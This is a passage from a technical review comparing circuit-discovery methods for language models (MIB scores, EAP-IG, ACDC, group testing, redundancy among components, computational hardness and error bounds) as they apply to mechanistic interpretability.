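CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

CPR (circuit performance ratio) is higher when circuits do the task well. CMD (circuit–model distance) is lower when circuits match the full model more closely, and zero is a perfect match. Mueller and colleagues estimated both from circuits of ten sizes, between 0.1% and 100% of the edges. They also trained a small model to contain a known IOI circuit, so they could check directly whether a method ranks the right edges highest.

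The next table gives some of their results. The first four columns show CMD, and the last shows the AUC on the known circuit, where higher is better. UGS is a learned-mask method. The layer-by-layer version of EAP-IG blends the activations of one layer at a time instead of the input embeddings.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | ARC challenge, Llama-3.1 | Known circuit |
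|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | not run | 0.28 |
| UGS | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | not run | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, layer by layer | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |

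Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG does best on average on both scores, and that EAP, UGS and the layer-by-layer version of EAP-IG are still competitive. Whole-component circuits probably do poorly because of how MIB measures size. It counts each included component as all of its outgoing edges, so these circuits cannot be as sparse.

Exact patching did best on IOI in GPT-2 small but badly on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: they used fewer prompts because exact patching is slow, and effects measured one edge at a time may not predict the effect of changing many edges together. Too few prompts cannot easily explain the AUC of 0.28, because random errors would pull it towards 0.5. An AUC of 0.28 means that exact patching usually ranked the true circuit's edges below the others.

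MIB's scores don't account for compute, which differs a lot between these methods. With five steps, EAP-IG needs a handful of passes per prompt pair. The layer-by-layer version needs about 32 times as many on Llama-3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. Exact patching took too long on the larger models, and UGS needed too much memory.

Both integrals also give little weight to sparse circuits. They use a linear scale for k, so half the weight in each score goes to circuits with more than 50% of the edges. A method whose circuits fail completely up to 1% of the edges and work perfectly from 2% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.015, better than most of the entries in the table. But 1% of GPT-2 small's edges is about 320, more than the 262 in the hand-traced Greater-Than circuit, so a low CMD is weak evidence that a method can find a circuit of that size.

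### The BlackboxNLP competition and overshoot

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition based on MIB. Three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods, which the organisers scored on prompts the teams had not seen.

One team averaged the scores from three versions of EAP and from Edge Pruning, whose masks were initialized with EAP-IG's estimates. This raised CPR on IOI from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43 for GPT-2 small and from 1.63 to 1.88 for Qwen-2.5.

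Another team repeatedly resampled the prompts, dropped edges whose estimated effects kept changing sign, and changed how the final circuit was chosen from the remaining edges. Its CMD was within 0.01 of EAP-IG's in eight of the nine combinations it entered. In the ninth, multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, its CMD was 0.45 and EAP-IG's was 0.14. The third team scored whole paths from input to output, which gave a CMD of 0.02 for IOI in GPT-2 small and 0.57 in Qwen-2.5.

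Arad and colleagues found no clear winner and did not compare running times. None of the entries used group tests or regression on random subsets. More recent methods have little room to improve on the easier tasks. For example, EAP-IG's CMD on IOI is already 0.03 or less. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports scores comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG.

A high CPR is harder to interpret. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 2 at every size, its CPR of 2 would seem excellent, but its CMD would be 1, which is worse than random. For any one set of circuits, CMD is at least the distance between CPR and 1. EAP-IG's CPR of 1.85 and CMD of 0.03 on GPT-2 small must therefore come from different circuits.

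*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares Matryoshka Attribution, the learned-mask method of Arora and colleagues, with JuntaLearner, a search method that accounts for interactions between components. Most of Matryoshka Attribution's lead in CPR on the MIB leaderboard came from overshoot, with circuits that outperformed the full model. On MIB's public test prompts, an untuned version of JuntaLearner had a lower CPR than Matryoshka Attribution but a better CMD.

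### Evidence against relying on gradients

Gradient-based methods look weaker when the circuit has to be very small. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared ACDC's circuits with EAP-IG circuits of the same size. In the four largest of the five Pythia models they tested, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's kept 2–15%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to work about as well.

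This comparison does not hold compute equal, since ACDC takes far more, but it does strengthen the case for running ACDC only on the edges that a gradient method keeps, as Syed and colleagues did. Suppose ACDC would find a 500-edge circuit in Pythia-1.4B, and EAP-IG needs 2,500 edges for similar accuracy. Running ACDC on those 2,500 edges instead of all 80,581 would cut the number of tests by a factor of about 32.

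Gradient-based methods sometimes fail to find faithful circuits. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied how seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters choose the right number of closing parentheses in a line of code. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching, did not produce reasonably faithful circuits in preliminary tests. The team instead patched attention heads exactly, one token position at a time, and kept every MLP block in the circuit to limit the computation.

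Exact patching found very small circuits in some cases, but in others the circuit was hardly sparse. CodeLlama-7B needed only five head-position pairs to reach a faithfulness of 0.97 on prompts that call for three parentheses, while GPT-2 XL needed 8,179 to reach 0.90 on prompts that call for two. Rai and colleagues do not report the scores of the failed gradient circuits, so it is hard to know how far the gradient method fell short or whether a larger circuit would have worked.

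### Rankings that depend on the test

Some disagreements between studies come from how they score circuits. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) compares six methods on IOI in GPT-2 small and scores each circuit in two ways. One test replaces activations outside the circuit with corrupted ones, and the other sets them to zero. The paper also counts how many of 15 known IOI heads are among each method's top 15 components. Its running times include scoring the circuits.

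| Method | Faithfulness, corrupted activations | Faithfulness, zeros | Known heads found | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 | 66 s |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 | 87 s |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 | 140 s |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 | 3,322 s |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 | 63 s |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 | 25 s |

EAP-GP is a version of EAP-IG that chooses its intermediate points differently, IBCircuit learns a mask, and CD-T tracks each component's contribution through the forward pass. EAP-GP ties for first place when ablated components are replaced with corrupted activations, but comes second to last when they are replaced with zeros. CD-T comes first with zeros, although it finds none of the known heads.

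ACDC may have done so much worse in the toolkit's comparison than in the Pythia study partly because the toolkit had to turn ACDC's circuit of edges into a fixed number of components. The ranking of methods also changes with the task. *IBCircuit* (2026) reports that its method recovered the known IOI circuit better than ACDC did, but was worse than ACDC on Greater-Than.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found that changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of discovery methods, and Seth and colleagues designed their tests partly in response. MIB's results also depend on the ablation method. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP has a CMD of 0.03 when it searches with corrupted activations and 0.28 when it searches with average activations. MIB tests circuits with corrupted activations, so methods that search with them have an advantage.

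The AtP* comparison avoids part of this problem because it scores components by their individual effects, which doesn't require choosing how to ablate the rest of the model. The results still depend on the choice of corrupted prompt.

### An experiment with modern group tests

None of these comparisons tests gradients against Hwang's method, a parallel group-testing design, or LASSO. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) comes closer than most work to comparing methods with equal resources. It gives EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a learned-mask method the same 100 prompts and limits each search to 30 minutes, but none of the four tests components in groups.

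A better comparison is feasible. For Llama-3.1-8B, an exact sweep of every attention head at every position (15,360 combinations) on 100 pairs of 15-token prompts would take a little over four hours at 100 runs per second. Adding every attention and MLP block at each position would take another 96,000 runs and cover the large components for which gradient-based estimates may be inaccurate.

With those effects known, researchers could run the experiment as follows:

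1. Choose several behaviours, including at least one where gradients have failed, such as closing parentheses. Tune thresholds and group sizes on separate behaviours.
2. Run attribution patching with and without the softmax repair, Blocks, Hwang's method, a parallel group-testing design, and LASSO on random subsets. Verify each method's candidates exactly.
3. Count the forward passes each method needs to verify the top 10 and top 50 components, both for 90% of them and for all of them.
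4. Build circuits of 10, 50 and 200 components from each method's results, and measure their faithfulness with corrupted and with average activations.

The experiment should also include a hybrid that first verifies the 100 largest gradient estimates. One version would then continue down the list, and the other would test the remaining 15,260 head-position pairs in groups.

Suppose one important head is still missing and is 600th in the gradient ranking. Continuing down the list would take 500 more runs per prompt pair, while binary splitting would take about 15 if every group test gave the right answer. Group testing could therefore repeat its search many times with different random groups and still use fewer runs. If group testing still did worse, the likely reason would be that small effects and interactions among thousands of patched heads hide the important head's effect.

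## Whether circuits are sparse, additive and unique

Group tests save runs only if few components matter, and several of the searches also assume that the components' effects are additive. A researcher who reports "the" circuit for a behaviour assumes that the model has only one. Each assumption holds for some behaviours but not others.

### How many components matter

Whether a circuit is sparse depends heavily on what researchers count. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used RelP to find the neurons behind subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, gave near-perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. Many researchers had assumed that single neurons mix too many concepts to form small circuits, and had trained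 extra networks to re-express the activations as learned features. The neuron circuits were about as small as the circuits made from those features.

The MLP block's output is a mixture of its neurons' activations. Circuits built from single coordinates of that output were about 100 times larger than circuits built from neurons.

Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons and 131,000 output coordinates, so switching from coordinates to neurons raises N, the number of candidates. It also sharply lowers k, the number of units in the circuit. If a circuit takes either 200 neurons or 20,000 coordinates, the counting bound is about 2,500 group tests for neurons and 81,000 for coordinates. A search over more candidates can therefore need fewer tests if the candidates match the units in which the model computes.

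Edges between neurons were much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges, a tenth of the candidates, to exceed 80% faithfulness. At that density, yes-or-no group tests could save at most about half the runs.

Even with a fixed unit, k depends on the question. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a model with GPT-2 small's architecture and counted neurons and single attention channels, about 46,000 in all. At the position where the model makes a prediction, 53 of these components carried 90% of the prediction. Removing 13 of them changed the prediction, and eight were enough to produce it with the rest of that position set to zero. In twelve models from other developers, with up to 7 billion parameters, 2 to 16 components were enough.

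These small numbers exclude computation earlier in the model. Oskin traced a prediction fully back through the model and found that it used 1–3% of the model. If that share stays constant as models grow, k rises in proportion to N, and yes-or-no group tests can reduce the number of tests by at most a factor of about 5 to 12.

Subject–verb agreement may also be an unusually sparse behaviour. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons without choosing a behaviour first. It ranked neurons by gradients on ten million prompts, grouped those that kept appearing together, and tested the groups on new prompts. A group passed if removing it changed the prediction substantially, and if removing nearly all the other neurons in the same layers instead changed the prediction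 very little.

Groups of up to 128 neurons passed in at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. They passed in twelve or more layers on 3.3%. Many of the groups handled common phrases, grammar or formatting. The other 90% of prompts may still have sparse mechanisms, because the method covers only the last token position and can miss groups that the model rarely uses on the training prompts.

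Researchers can also make a model sparser before they search it for circuits. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, trained GPT-2 and OLMo-7B further with a penalty on attention between tokens. Afterward, both models used less than 0.5% of their possible token-to-token links, and prediction loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 for OLMo-7B.

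After sparse retraining, the circuits that explained 90% of a behaviour needed 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges, where an edge is a link between two token positions inside one head rather than a connection between components. Counted in heads, the circuits shrank by a factor of 1.4 to 4.5. GPT-2's circuit for copying a letter sequence went from 61 heads to 9. The original model may do the same task differently from the retrained one, so the method is more useful to developers who can deploy the sparse version than to auditors who must examine an existing model.

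### A backup pair and a cancelling pair

Sparsity alone doesn't make a search reliable, because two important components can hide each other. Take an invented model with eight components, of which only numbers 3 and 6 matter. Call them A and B. Each has a value of 1 on the clean prompt and 0 when patched, and the score is

s = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Either component is enough to keep the score at 1, so patching A or B alone has no effect, but patching both lowers the score by 1.

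- **Single-component sweep.** All eight effects are zero, so the sweep finds nothing.
- **ACDC.** It keeps whichever of the two it tests second, as in the earlier three-head example.
- **Gradients.** The slope with respect to a is 1 − b, which is zero on the clean prompt, so attribution patching gives both components an estimate of zero. Starting from the corrupted prompt gives both a slope of 1. EAP-IG with five steps also finds both, with estimates of −0.4.
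- **Binary splitting.** Patching all eight lowers the score by 1. Patching 1–4 does nothing, so the method concludes that the important component is among 5–8. Patching 5–6 does nothing either, which leaves 7–8, and patching 7 does nothing. The search reports component 8, which has no effect at all.
- **Subset regression.** With half the components patched in each run, A and B each get an expected weight of −0.5, like the redundant heads earlier. ProxySPEX can also show that they interact.

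Binary splitting works better here if groups that test negative stay patched for the rest of the search. With 1–4 still patched after testing negative, patching 5–6 lowers the score, and the next test identifies B. Patching B alone in an exact run would still show zero effect, so the researcher has to verify B with A patched.

For the second example, suppose components 3 and 6, called C and D, act independently. Patching C lowers the score by 1, and patching D raises it by 1. These effects are additive, and the sweep, the gradients and the regression all recover them. ACDC with KL divergence keeps both components, since deleting either one changes the predictions. Binary splitting patches all eight components together, so the two effects cancel and it stops after measuring no change.

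Starting with two random groups of four helps only if C and D land in different groups. They land in the same group with probability 3/7, so five independent random divisions would all fail to separate them about 1.4% of the time.

| Search | Backup pair | Cancelling pair |
|---|---|---|
| Single-component sweep | neither | both |
| ACDC with KL | one, depending on order | both |
| Attribution patching from the clean prompt | neither | both |
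| Binary splitting of the whole set | wrong component in this example | neither |
| Regression, half the components patched | both | both |

A group test detects two backup components only when they are in the same group, and two opposing components only when they are in different groups.

Learned masks would probably drop both C and D, because the KL stays at zero as long as the two masks decrease together. Whether this is a mistake depends on the researcher's aim. A circuit without C and D reproduces the output, but it leaves out two components that could each change that output.

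### How often this happens in real models

The best-known case of self-repair is the IOI circuit's backup heads, which take over when the name movers are removed. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues described a similar response, the "hydra effect", which Bayat Makou and colleagues summarise as backup heads contributing more after important heads are ablated. Exact patching measures the damage after self-repair, so it can understate how much a component contributes to a normal run.

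Shilov and colleagues found a clear example among neurons. Six neurons in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B promote words that begin with a vowel after "an". The researchers removed almost all the other neurons in those layers and tested every subset of the six:

| Neurons removed from the group | KL from the full model |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06–0.07 |
| The strongest and one particular partner | 0.65 |
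| Those two and a particular third | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Testing the neurons in this group one at a time would find almost nothing. Gradients still helped to identify the group, probably because neurons that only partly replace one another have small gradients, and these recurred across many prompts. Not every group is redundant. In a group that copies names from earlier text, removing a single neuron raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

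Models can also recall facts by alternative routes. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) used prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They looked for a small set of layers that could process the name and still lead to "German" while the skipped layers received activations for a different person. They then let the search use deeper layers and checked whether it found another set.

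The search found an alternative set of layers for 80.1% of 2,000 facts in Llama 3.1 8B and 82.7% in Qwen3 8B. The alternatives were longer, averaging 9.5 layers in Llama compared with 5.9 for the original sets. The two sets could share layers, so this is weaker evidence against uniqueness than finding two separate routes would be. The search was also greedy, so it may have missed further alternatives. Hochman and colleagues don't know whether the model uses the deeper routes in a normal run.

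Opposing contributions seem to be very common. Across 18 models, Oskin found that contributions against the predicted token totalled a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. This is a bad sign for tests that patch thousands of neurons at once. However, Oskin measured components' direct contributions to the output, many of which would be the same on two closely matched prompts, so patching would not change them.

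Most interactions may still be small. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) measured them exhaustively for groups of 12 neurons in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. To answer "Scar", a model has to identify Simba on the way. Yavuz copied the 12 neurons' activations from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is, which made the models favour "Simba". Across all the questions, this patching made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while patching 12 random neurons never did.

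Yavuz patched all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. A scaled sum of the neurons' individual effects explained 84–90% of the variation, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs interacted by more than the threshold. The typical subset had about 80% of the effect predicted by the sum, which suggests some overlap between neurons. But half of each group consisted of the neurons with the strongest individual effects, and the rest were chosen using gradient estimates, so the selection favoured neurons that have an effect on their own and would rarely have included pure backups.

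Additive effects also don't prove that a group handles the content of the question. In a separate test on capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero lowered Qwen3-0.6B's preference for the right answer by 27%, and their effects were almost perfectly additive. Replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for all the questions.

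### Several circuits for one behaviour

In Yavuz's full enumeration, the smallest set sufficient to change an answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, at least two minimal sets had no neuron in common.

There can be several sufficient circuits even without redundancy. Suppose each of four neurons lowers the model's preference for "Scar" by 1, and the effects add up exactly. If the original preference is 1.5, any two neurons are enough to reverse it, so neurons 1 and 2 form one sufficient set and neurons 3 and 4 form another. If the preference is 3.5, it takes all four. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases, but the circuit looks unique only when the original preference is strong.

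The data fit this pattern. Separate sufficient sets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a preference below 4 logits, and in 4 of the 13 cases above that. Yavuz chose the 4-logit cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the exact figures need a new test.

Chen and colleagues searched for different circuits by penalising edges that an earlier circuit had used. For IOI in GPT-2 small they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each chose the right name every time when all edges outside it were set to zero. The two circuits shared only 96 edges, about twice what chance would produce.

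I would not call these two circuits independent mechanisms. Removing the first from the model leaves 1,193 edges of the second in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about chance. Either the shared edges are essential to the second circuit, or other active edges interfere with it. Only 11 edges were common to 20 such circuits, but keeping only those 11 still produced the right name more than 90% of the time.

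Chen and colleagues reduced this core to three edges with 86.7% accuracy. When they prohibited all three, their search found no IOI circuit above 80%. It succeeded when they treated the two orders of the names as separate tasks, which is easier because a circuit can then choose correctly by always copying the name in the same position.

Cutting any one of the three edges in the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but cutting any two lowered it to about 31%. This is puzzling because the edges form a single chain, so a second cut should have little effect beyond the first.

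The test also affects how much circuits can differ, because reproducing more of the model's behaviour leaves less freedom in choosing edges. With Edge Pruning on IOI, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their combined edges when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* supports a less radical view. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted their 75 ACDC circuits from five Pythia models on a task that required copying a token from earlier in a random sequence. They varied how common the tokens were and repeated each extraction three times. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits for tokens of the same frequency shared on average only 38.5% of their combined edges, and two for tokens of different frequencies shared 36.6%.

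Edges found at only one frequency improved performance at other frequencies 81–97% as much as at their own, so they were less specialised than they appeared. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most frequencies recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. The researchers also trained small transformers that used different components for two rules, and their tests detected the difference. The Pythia circuits therefore look like different selections from one mechanism, at least at the level of whole heads and MLP blocks.

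According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) studied networks trained on logical functions and small enough to check every candidate explanation. It found that several circuits reproduced a network's output without error, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network's internal states. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size. Researchers therefore can't identify the right explanation from a perfect faithfulness score, even after an exhaustive search.

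### What "the" circuit can mean

For the backup pair, {A} and {B} are each a faithful circuit. Their intersection is empty and their union contains both components. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* similarly distinguishes the smallest faithful circuit, which needs only one branch of each OR gate, from a circuit whose removal stops the behaviour, which needs every branch.

When a model has several faithful circuits for a task, reporting one is enough to show a way the model can perform it, but a researcher who wants to disable the behaviour needs the alternatives too.

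Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the extraction and keeping the edges that appear in most runs, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points in their experiments. This removes edges that appear by chance, but it handles backups badly. If about half the ACDC runs keep A and the rest keep B, a small difference in the counts determines whether the final circuit includes only one of them or neither. Researchers should publish how often each component appeared as well as the final circuit.

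### Measurements to take before a search

A small pilot can show which of these problems to expect. To estimate sparsity, a researcher can patch random groups of heads and count how many groups have almost no effect. If k of 1,024 heads matter and each group contains 64 heads, the expected share of such groups is about (15/16)ᵏ. If 60 of 100 groups have almost no effect, k is about 8, and group tests could save many runs. If only 10 do, k is about 36 and the saving is much smaller. The estimate assumes that heads don't mask each other's effects and that many weak effects don't add up to a noticeable one, so the researcher should repeat it with smaller groups.

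Testing a group and its two halves gives a first check on additivity:

| Effect of the group | Effects of the halves | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 and 0 | backups in different halves |
| −1 | −0.5 and −0.5 | additive effects, possibly many weak ones |
| −1 | −1 and −1 | each half contains something the behaviour needs |
| 0 | −1 and +1 | opposing effects |

This takes three patched runs per prompt pair. A single division can put both backups in the same half, so the researcher should try several. Ten random divisions of a large group have about a 99.9% chance of separating a given pair at least once.

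Gradient estimates from both the clean and corrupted prompts take about as much compute as eight forward passes. A component that scores highly only from the corrupted prompt may have a backup, and one that scores highly only from the clean prompt may depend on another component. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* uses the same comparison to separate OR from AND structures, and treats components found from both prompts as additive. It also warns that using a stricter cut-off for one prompt than for the other will misclassify some additive components.

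Opposing effects are a reason to group components by the predicted sign of their effect. If the pilot suggests that there are backup components, patching many components per run and fitting a regression is better than patching one component at a time.

To check for alternative circuits, the researcher can run a short search several times with different orders or random seeds. Components that often appear, but never in the same circuit, are good candidates for backups of each other. Patching two of them together takes one more run per prompt pair, and a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects would confirm that they are backups.

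## What error guarantees are possible

A researcher who has finished a search may want a guarantee that reaches beyond the components on the list. Such a guarantee can make one of four claims:

1. The search missed no component with a large single effect.
2. The estimated effects are close to the true ones.
3. The selected components reproduce the behaviour as a set.
4. The same search on other data would find the same circuit.

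Evidence for one of these guarantees is often weak evidence for the others. The recovery bounds for group testing concern missed components, while the theorem behind Guided-AP and the bounds on the Taylor remainder concern the accuracy of estimates.

On the prompts it uses, an exact sweep shows which effects a search missed and how accurate its estimates are. Claims about sets of heads cannot be checked exhaustively, because 1,024 heads have 2¹⁰²⁴ subsets.

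### Why the smallest working circuit is hard to find

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether an algorithm could avoid trying all the subsets. They studied multilayer perceptrons, which are similar to a transformer's MLP blocks, and treated each neuron as a component. Assuming standard conjectures, they proved that for many versions of the problem, no efficient algorithm works on every network.

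In one of their problems, the bounded local sufficient circuit, the researcher starts with a network, one input and a size limit u. The task is to find at most u neurons that produce the network's output on that input when all other neurons are removed, or to report that no such set exists.

The proof turns a known hard problem into a circuit search. A clique is a group of people who all know one another, and no known efficient algorithm can always tell whether a social network contains a clique of k people. Adolfi and colleagues build a neural network from the social network:

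1. One input neuron switches on a neuron for every person.
2. Each friendship has a neuron that fires only if both friends' neurons fire.
3. The output neuron fires only if at least k(k − 1)/2 friendship neurons fire, which is the number of friendships in a clique of k people.

A working circuit needs k(k − 1)/2 friendship neurons, one neuron for each person in those friendships, and the input and output neurons. If the size limit is k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2, the friendships can involve only k people, who must therefore all be friends with each other and form a clique. For k = 20, the limit is 190 + 20 + 2 = 212 neurons. An algorithm that always found such circuits efficiently would also find cliques efficiently.

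This makes the problem NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit is quick, but an efficient method of finding one would give efficient methods for thousands of other hard problems. The problem is also NP-complete when the neurons outside the circuit carry activations from another input instead of zeros, which is closer to activation patching. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is probably even harder, because checking a proposed circuit is then itself hard.

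Another of their problems, circuit robustness, is closely related to backup components. The task is to decide whether the output stays the same no matter which k or fewer neurons are removed from a set H. This problem is coNP-complete, so it is easy to check that a given subset changes the output, but there may be no easy way to check that none does.

Testing robustness is manageable when H is small. A set of 20 neurons has about a million subsets, which a researcher could test on a small model. A shortlist of 50 heads leaves 974 others. Testing every subset of those is impossible, and just ruling out damaging pairs takes 473,851 runs per prompt pair.

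### What the refuted hypothesis changes

The main hardness results depend on two conjectures. One is P ≠ NP, the unproven conjecture that some problems with quickly checkable solutions have no polynomial-time algorithm. The NP-completeness results show that a problem is intractable if this conjecture is true.

The other conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1], concerns problems in which some quantity, such as the size of the circuit, is small. Such problems may have algorithms whose running time is exponential only in that quantity. If the conjecture holds, no such algorithm exists for finding sufficient circuits. This is true even in shallow networks, because the clique construction uses only four layers and connection weights of 0 and 1.

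Neither conjecture is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which AI systems refuted in October 2026. ETH concerned 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for n variables so that every clause in a list holds, where each clause offers three alternatives. It held that every algorithm needs time of at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post on the result, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, for a formula with m clauses, as

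(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm of its own.

The refutation of ETH removes one argument that small circuits are hard to find. *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability* sets out a chain in which ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], which implies P ≠ NP. With ETH false, the chain no longer supports the other two conjectures, but they could still be true.

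It also removes the support for a more precise lower bound. Under ETH, the time needed to find a clique of k people in a network of n had to grow roughly as n to a power proportional to k. The clique construction then implied that the time needed to find a circuit of u neurons had to grow roughly as the size of the neural network to a power proportional to √u.

The new algorithm is unlikely to help circuit searches in practice. Researchers can translate the local circuit problems into 3-SAT, but the exponent is still enormous. If we ignore the hidden constant and take logarithms to base 2, the exponent is about 0.97n for a million variables.

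### Why easy cases can still exist

A hardness proof requires only that some networks be difficult, and the clique network is unusual. Suppose it represents 1,000 people and 50,000 friendships, with k = 20. The output neuron requires only 190 active friendship neurons, so apart from the input and output neurons, removing any single neuron has no effect. Removing a random half of the people still leaves about 12,500 friendships. Sweeps and moderate group tests would find nothing, because the network contains an enormous number of working circuits and only the smallest are hard to find.

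The running example, with eight important heads among 1,024 and additive effects, is easy because each important head has a detectable effect when patched alone. Sparsity alone would not make the search easy, since the clique problem is hard even though it also involves finding a small circuit.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far is against it. The evidence on additivity and redundancy is more mixed. Some groups of neurons in language models have nearly additive effects, while in other groups the neurons mask one another's effects almost completely.

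Researchers can also ask for less. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal circuit as one that works and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it. Finding one takes very few tests:

1. List the neurons in any order. Keeping all of them works, and keeping none fails.
2. Keep only the first half of the list. If that works, look for a shorter list. If it fails, look for a longer one.
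3. Continue until a list works but the list with one neuron fewer fails. That neuron is the breaking point.

For 1,024 components, this takes about ten tests. The circuit may still contain hundreds of components that do nothing. Adolfi and colleagues think ACDC often gives useful results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, though it is unlikely to find the smallest ones reliably.

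### Bounding the effects that a search missed

None of this hardness applies to single effects, so a guarantee about missed components is much easier to get. Kramár and colleagues designed a diagnostic that gives one without patching every remaining component. It uses the Subsampling method, but for a different purpose:

1. Rank all components with AtP* and set aside the top 1,024.
2. Patch random subsets of the remaining components, and record the joint effect each time.
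3. For each remaining component c, calculate the Subsampling estimate Ê(c), the difference between the averages with and without c patched.
4. Choose a threshold θ, and test the hypothesis that the true effect of c is at least θ in size.
5. Take the component for which the evidence against this hypothesis is weakest. If even that evidence is strong enough, conclude that every remaining effect is below θ.
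6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with other thresholds to find the smallest θ that passes. This is the upper bound.

The test in step 4 is Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that the two groups of runs vary equally. Its statistic is

t = (θ − |Ê(c)|) / SE(c)

where SE(c) is the standard error of the estimate. A large t means that the estimate lies far below θ.

This method assumes that a large effect is present unless the data rule it out, whereas statistical tests usually assume that an effect is absent. With few runs, it therefore gives a loose bound, while an ordinary test would probably fail to detect the effect. It needs no correction for testing millions of components, because the researcher can claim the bound only if every component passes.

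As an invented example, suppose a million neurons remain. The missed neuron has an effect of 0.5, and the others have effects of about 0.0005. With 2,000 runs that each patch 3% of the neurons, the standard error for the missed neuron is about 0.011, and the bound at 99% confidence is about 0.53. This neuron is easy to identify as the source of the bound, so the researcher measures its effect exactly by patching it alone, then sets it aside. Another 2,000 runs lower the bound to below 0.1. This takes about 4,000 runs in total on one prompt pair, compared with a million for an exact sweep.

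The final bound depends only weakly on the number of neurons. If there were a thousand times as many neurons but the sum of squared effects stayed the same, the bound would rise by less than 20%.

Kramár and colleagues ran the diagnostic on Pythia-12B and plotted the bounds at confidence levels of 90%, 99% and 99.9%. On a single prompt pair where AtP* had missed a fairly large effect, the diagnostic found the largest missed effect reasonably early. On a set of prompt pairs with no large miss, the bound kept falling as they added runs. For that set, the diagnostic needed much less compute than verifying the 1,024 components they had set aside, which would take 102,400 runs on 100 pairs.

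The confidence levels depend on two assumptions. The first is that effects are nearly additive. Suppose a neuron has an effect of 0.5 only when 50 other neurons are intact. If each run patches 3% of the neurons, all 50 are intact in about 22% of runs, so the neuron's expected estimate is only 0.11. More runs would make the bound more precise but would not correct this error. Patching fewer neurons per run would reduce the error, and at 1% the expected estimate rises to 0.30.

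The second assumption is that the joint effects are roughly normally distributed and not skewed. Kramár and colleagues inspected the data and found that this tended to be true. They suggest that a bootstrap test, which resamples the recorded runs instead of assuming a normal distribution, may be more reliable but needs more computation.

The bound also applies to a component's average effect over the prompts. A component that raises the score on half the prompts and lowers it equally on the other half has an average effect of zero. Kramár and colleagues found that effects of opposite sign often cancel across prompts, so even when the bound is low, some remaining components may be important on individual prompts.

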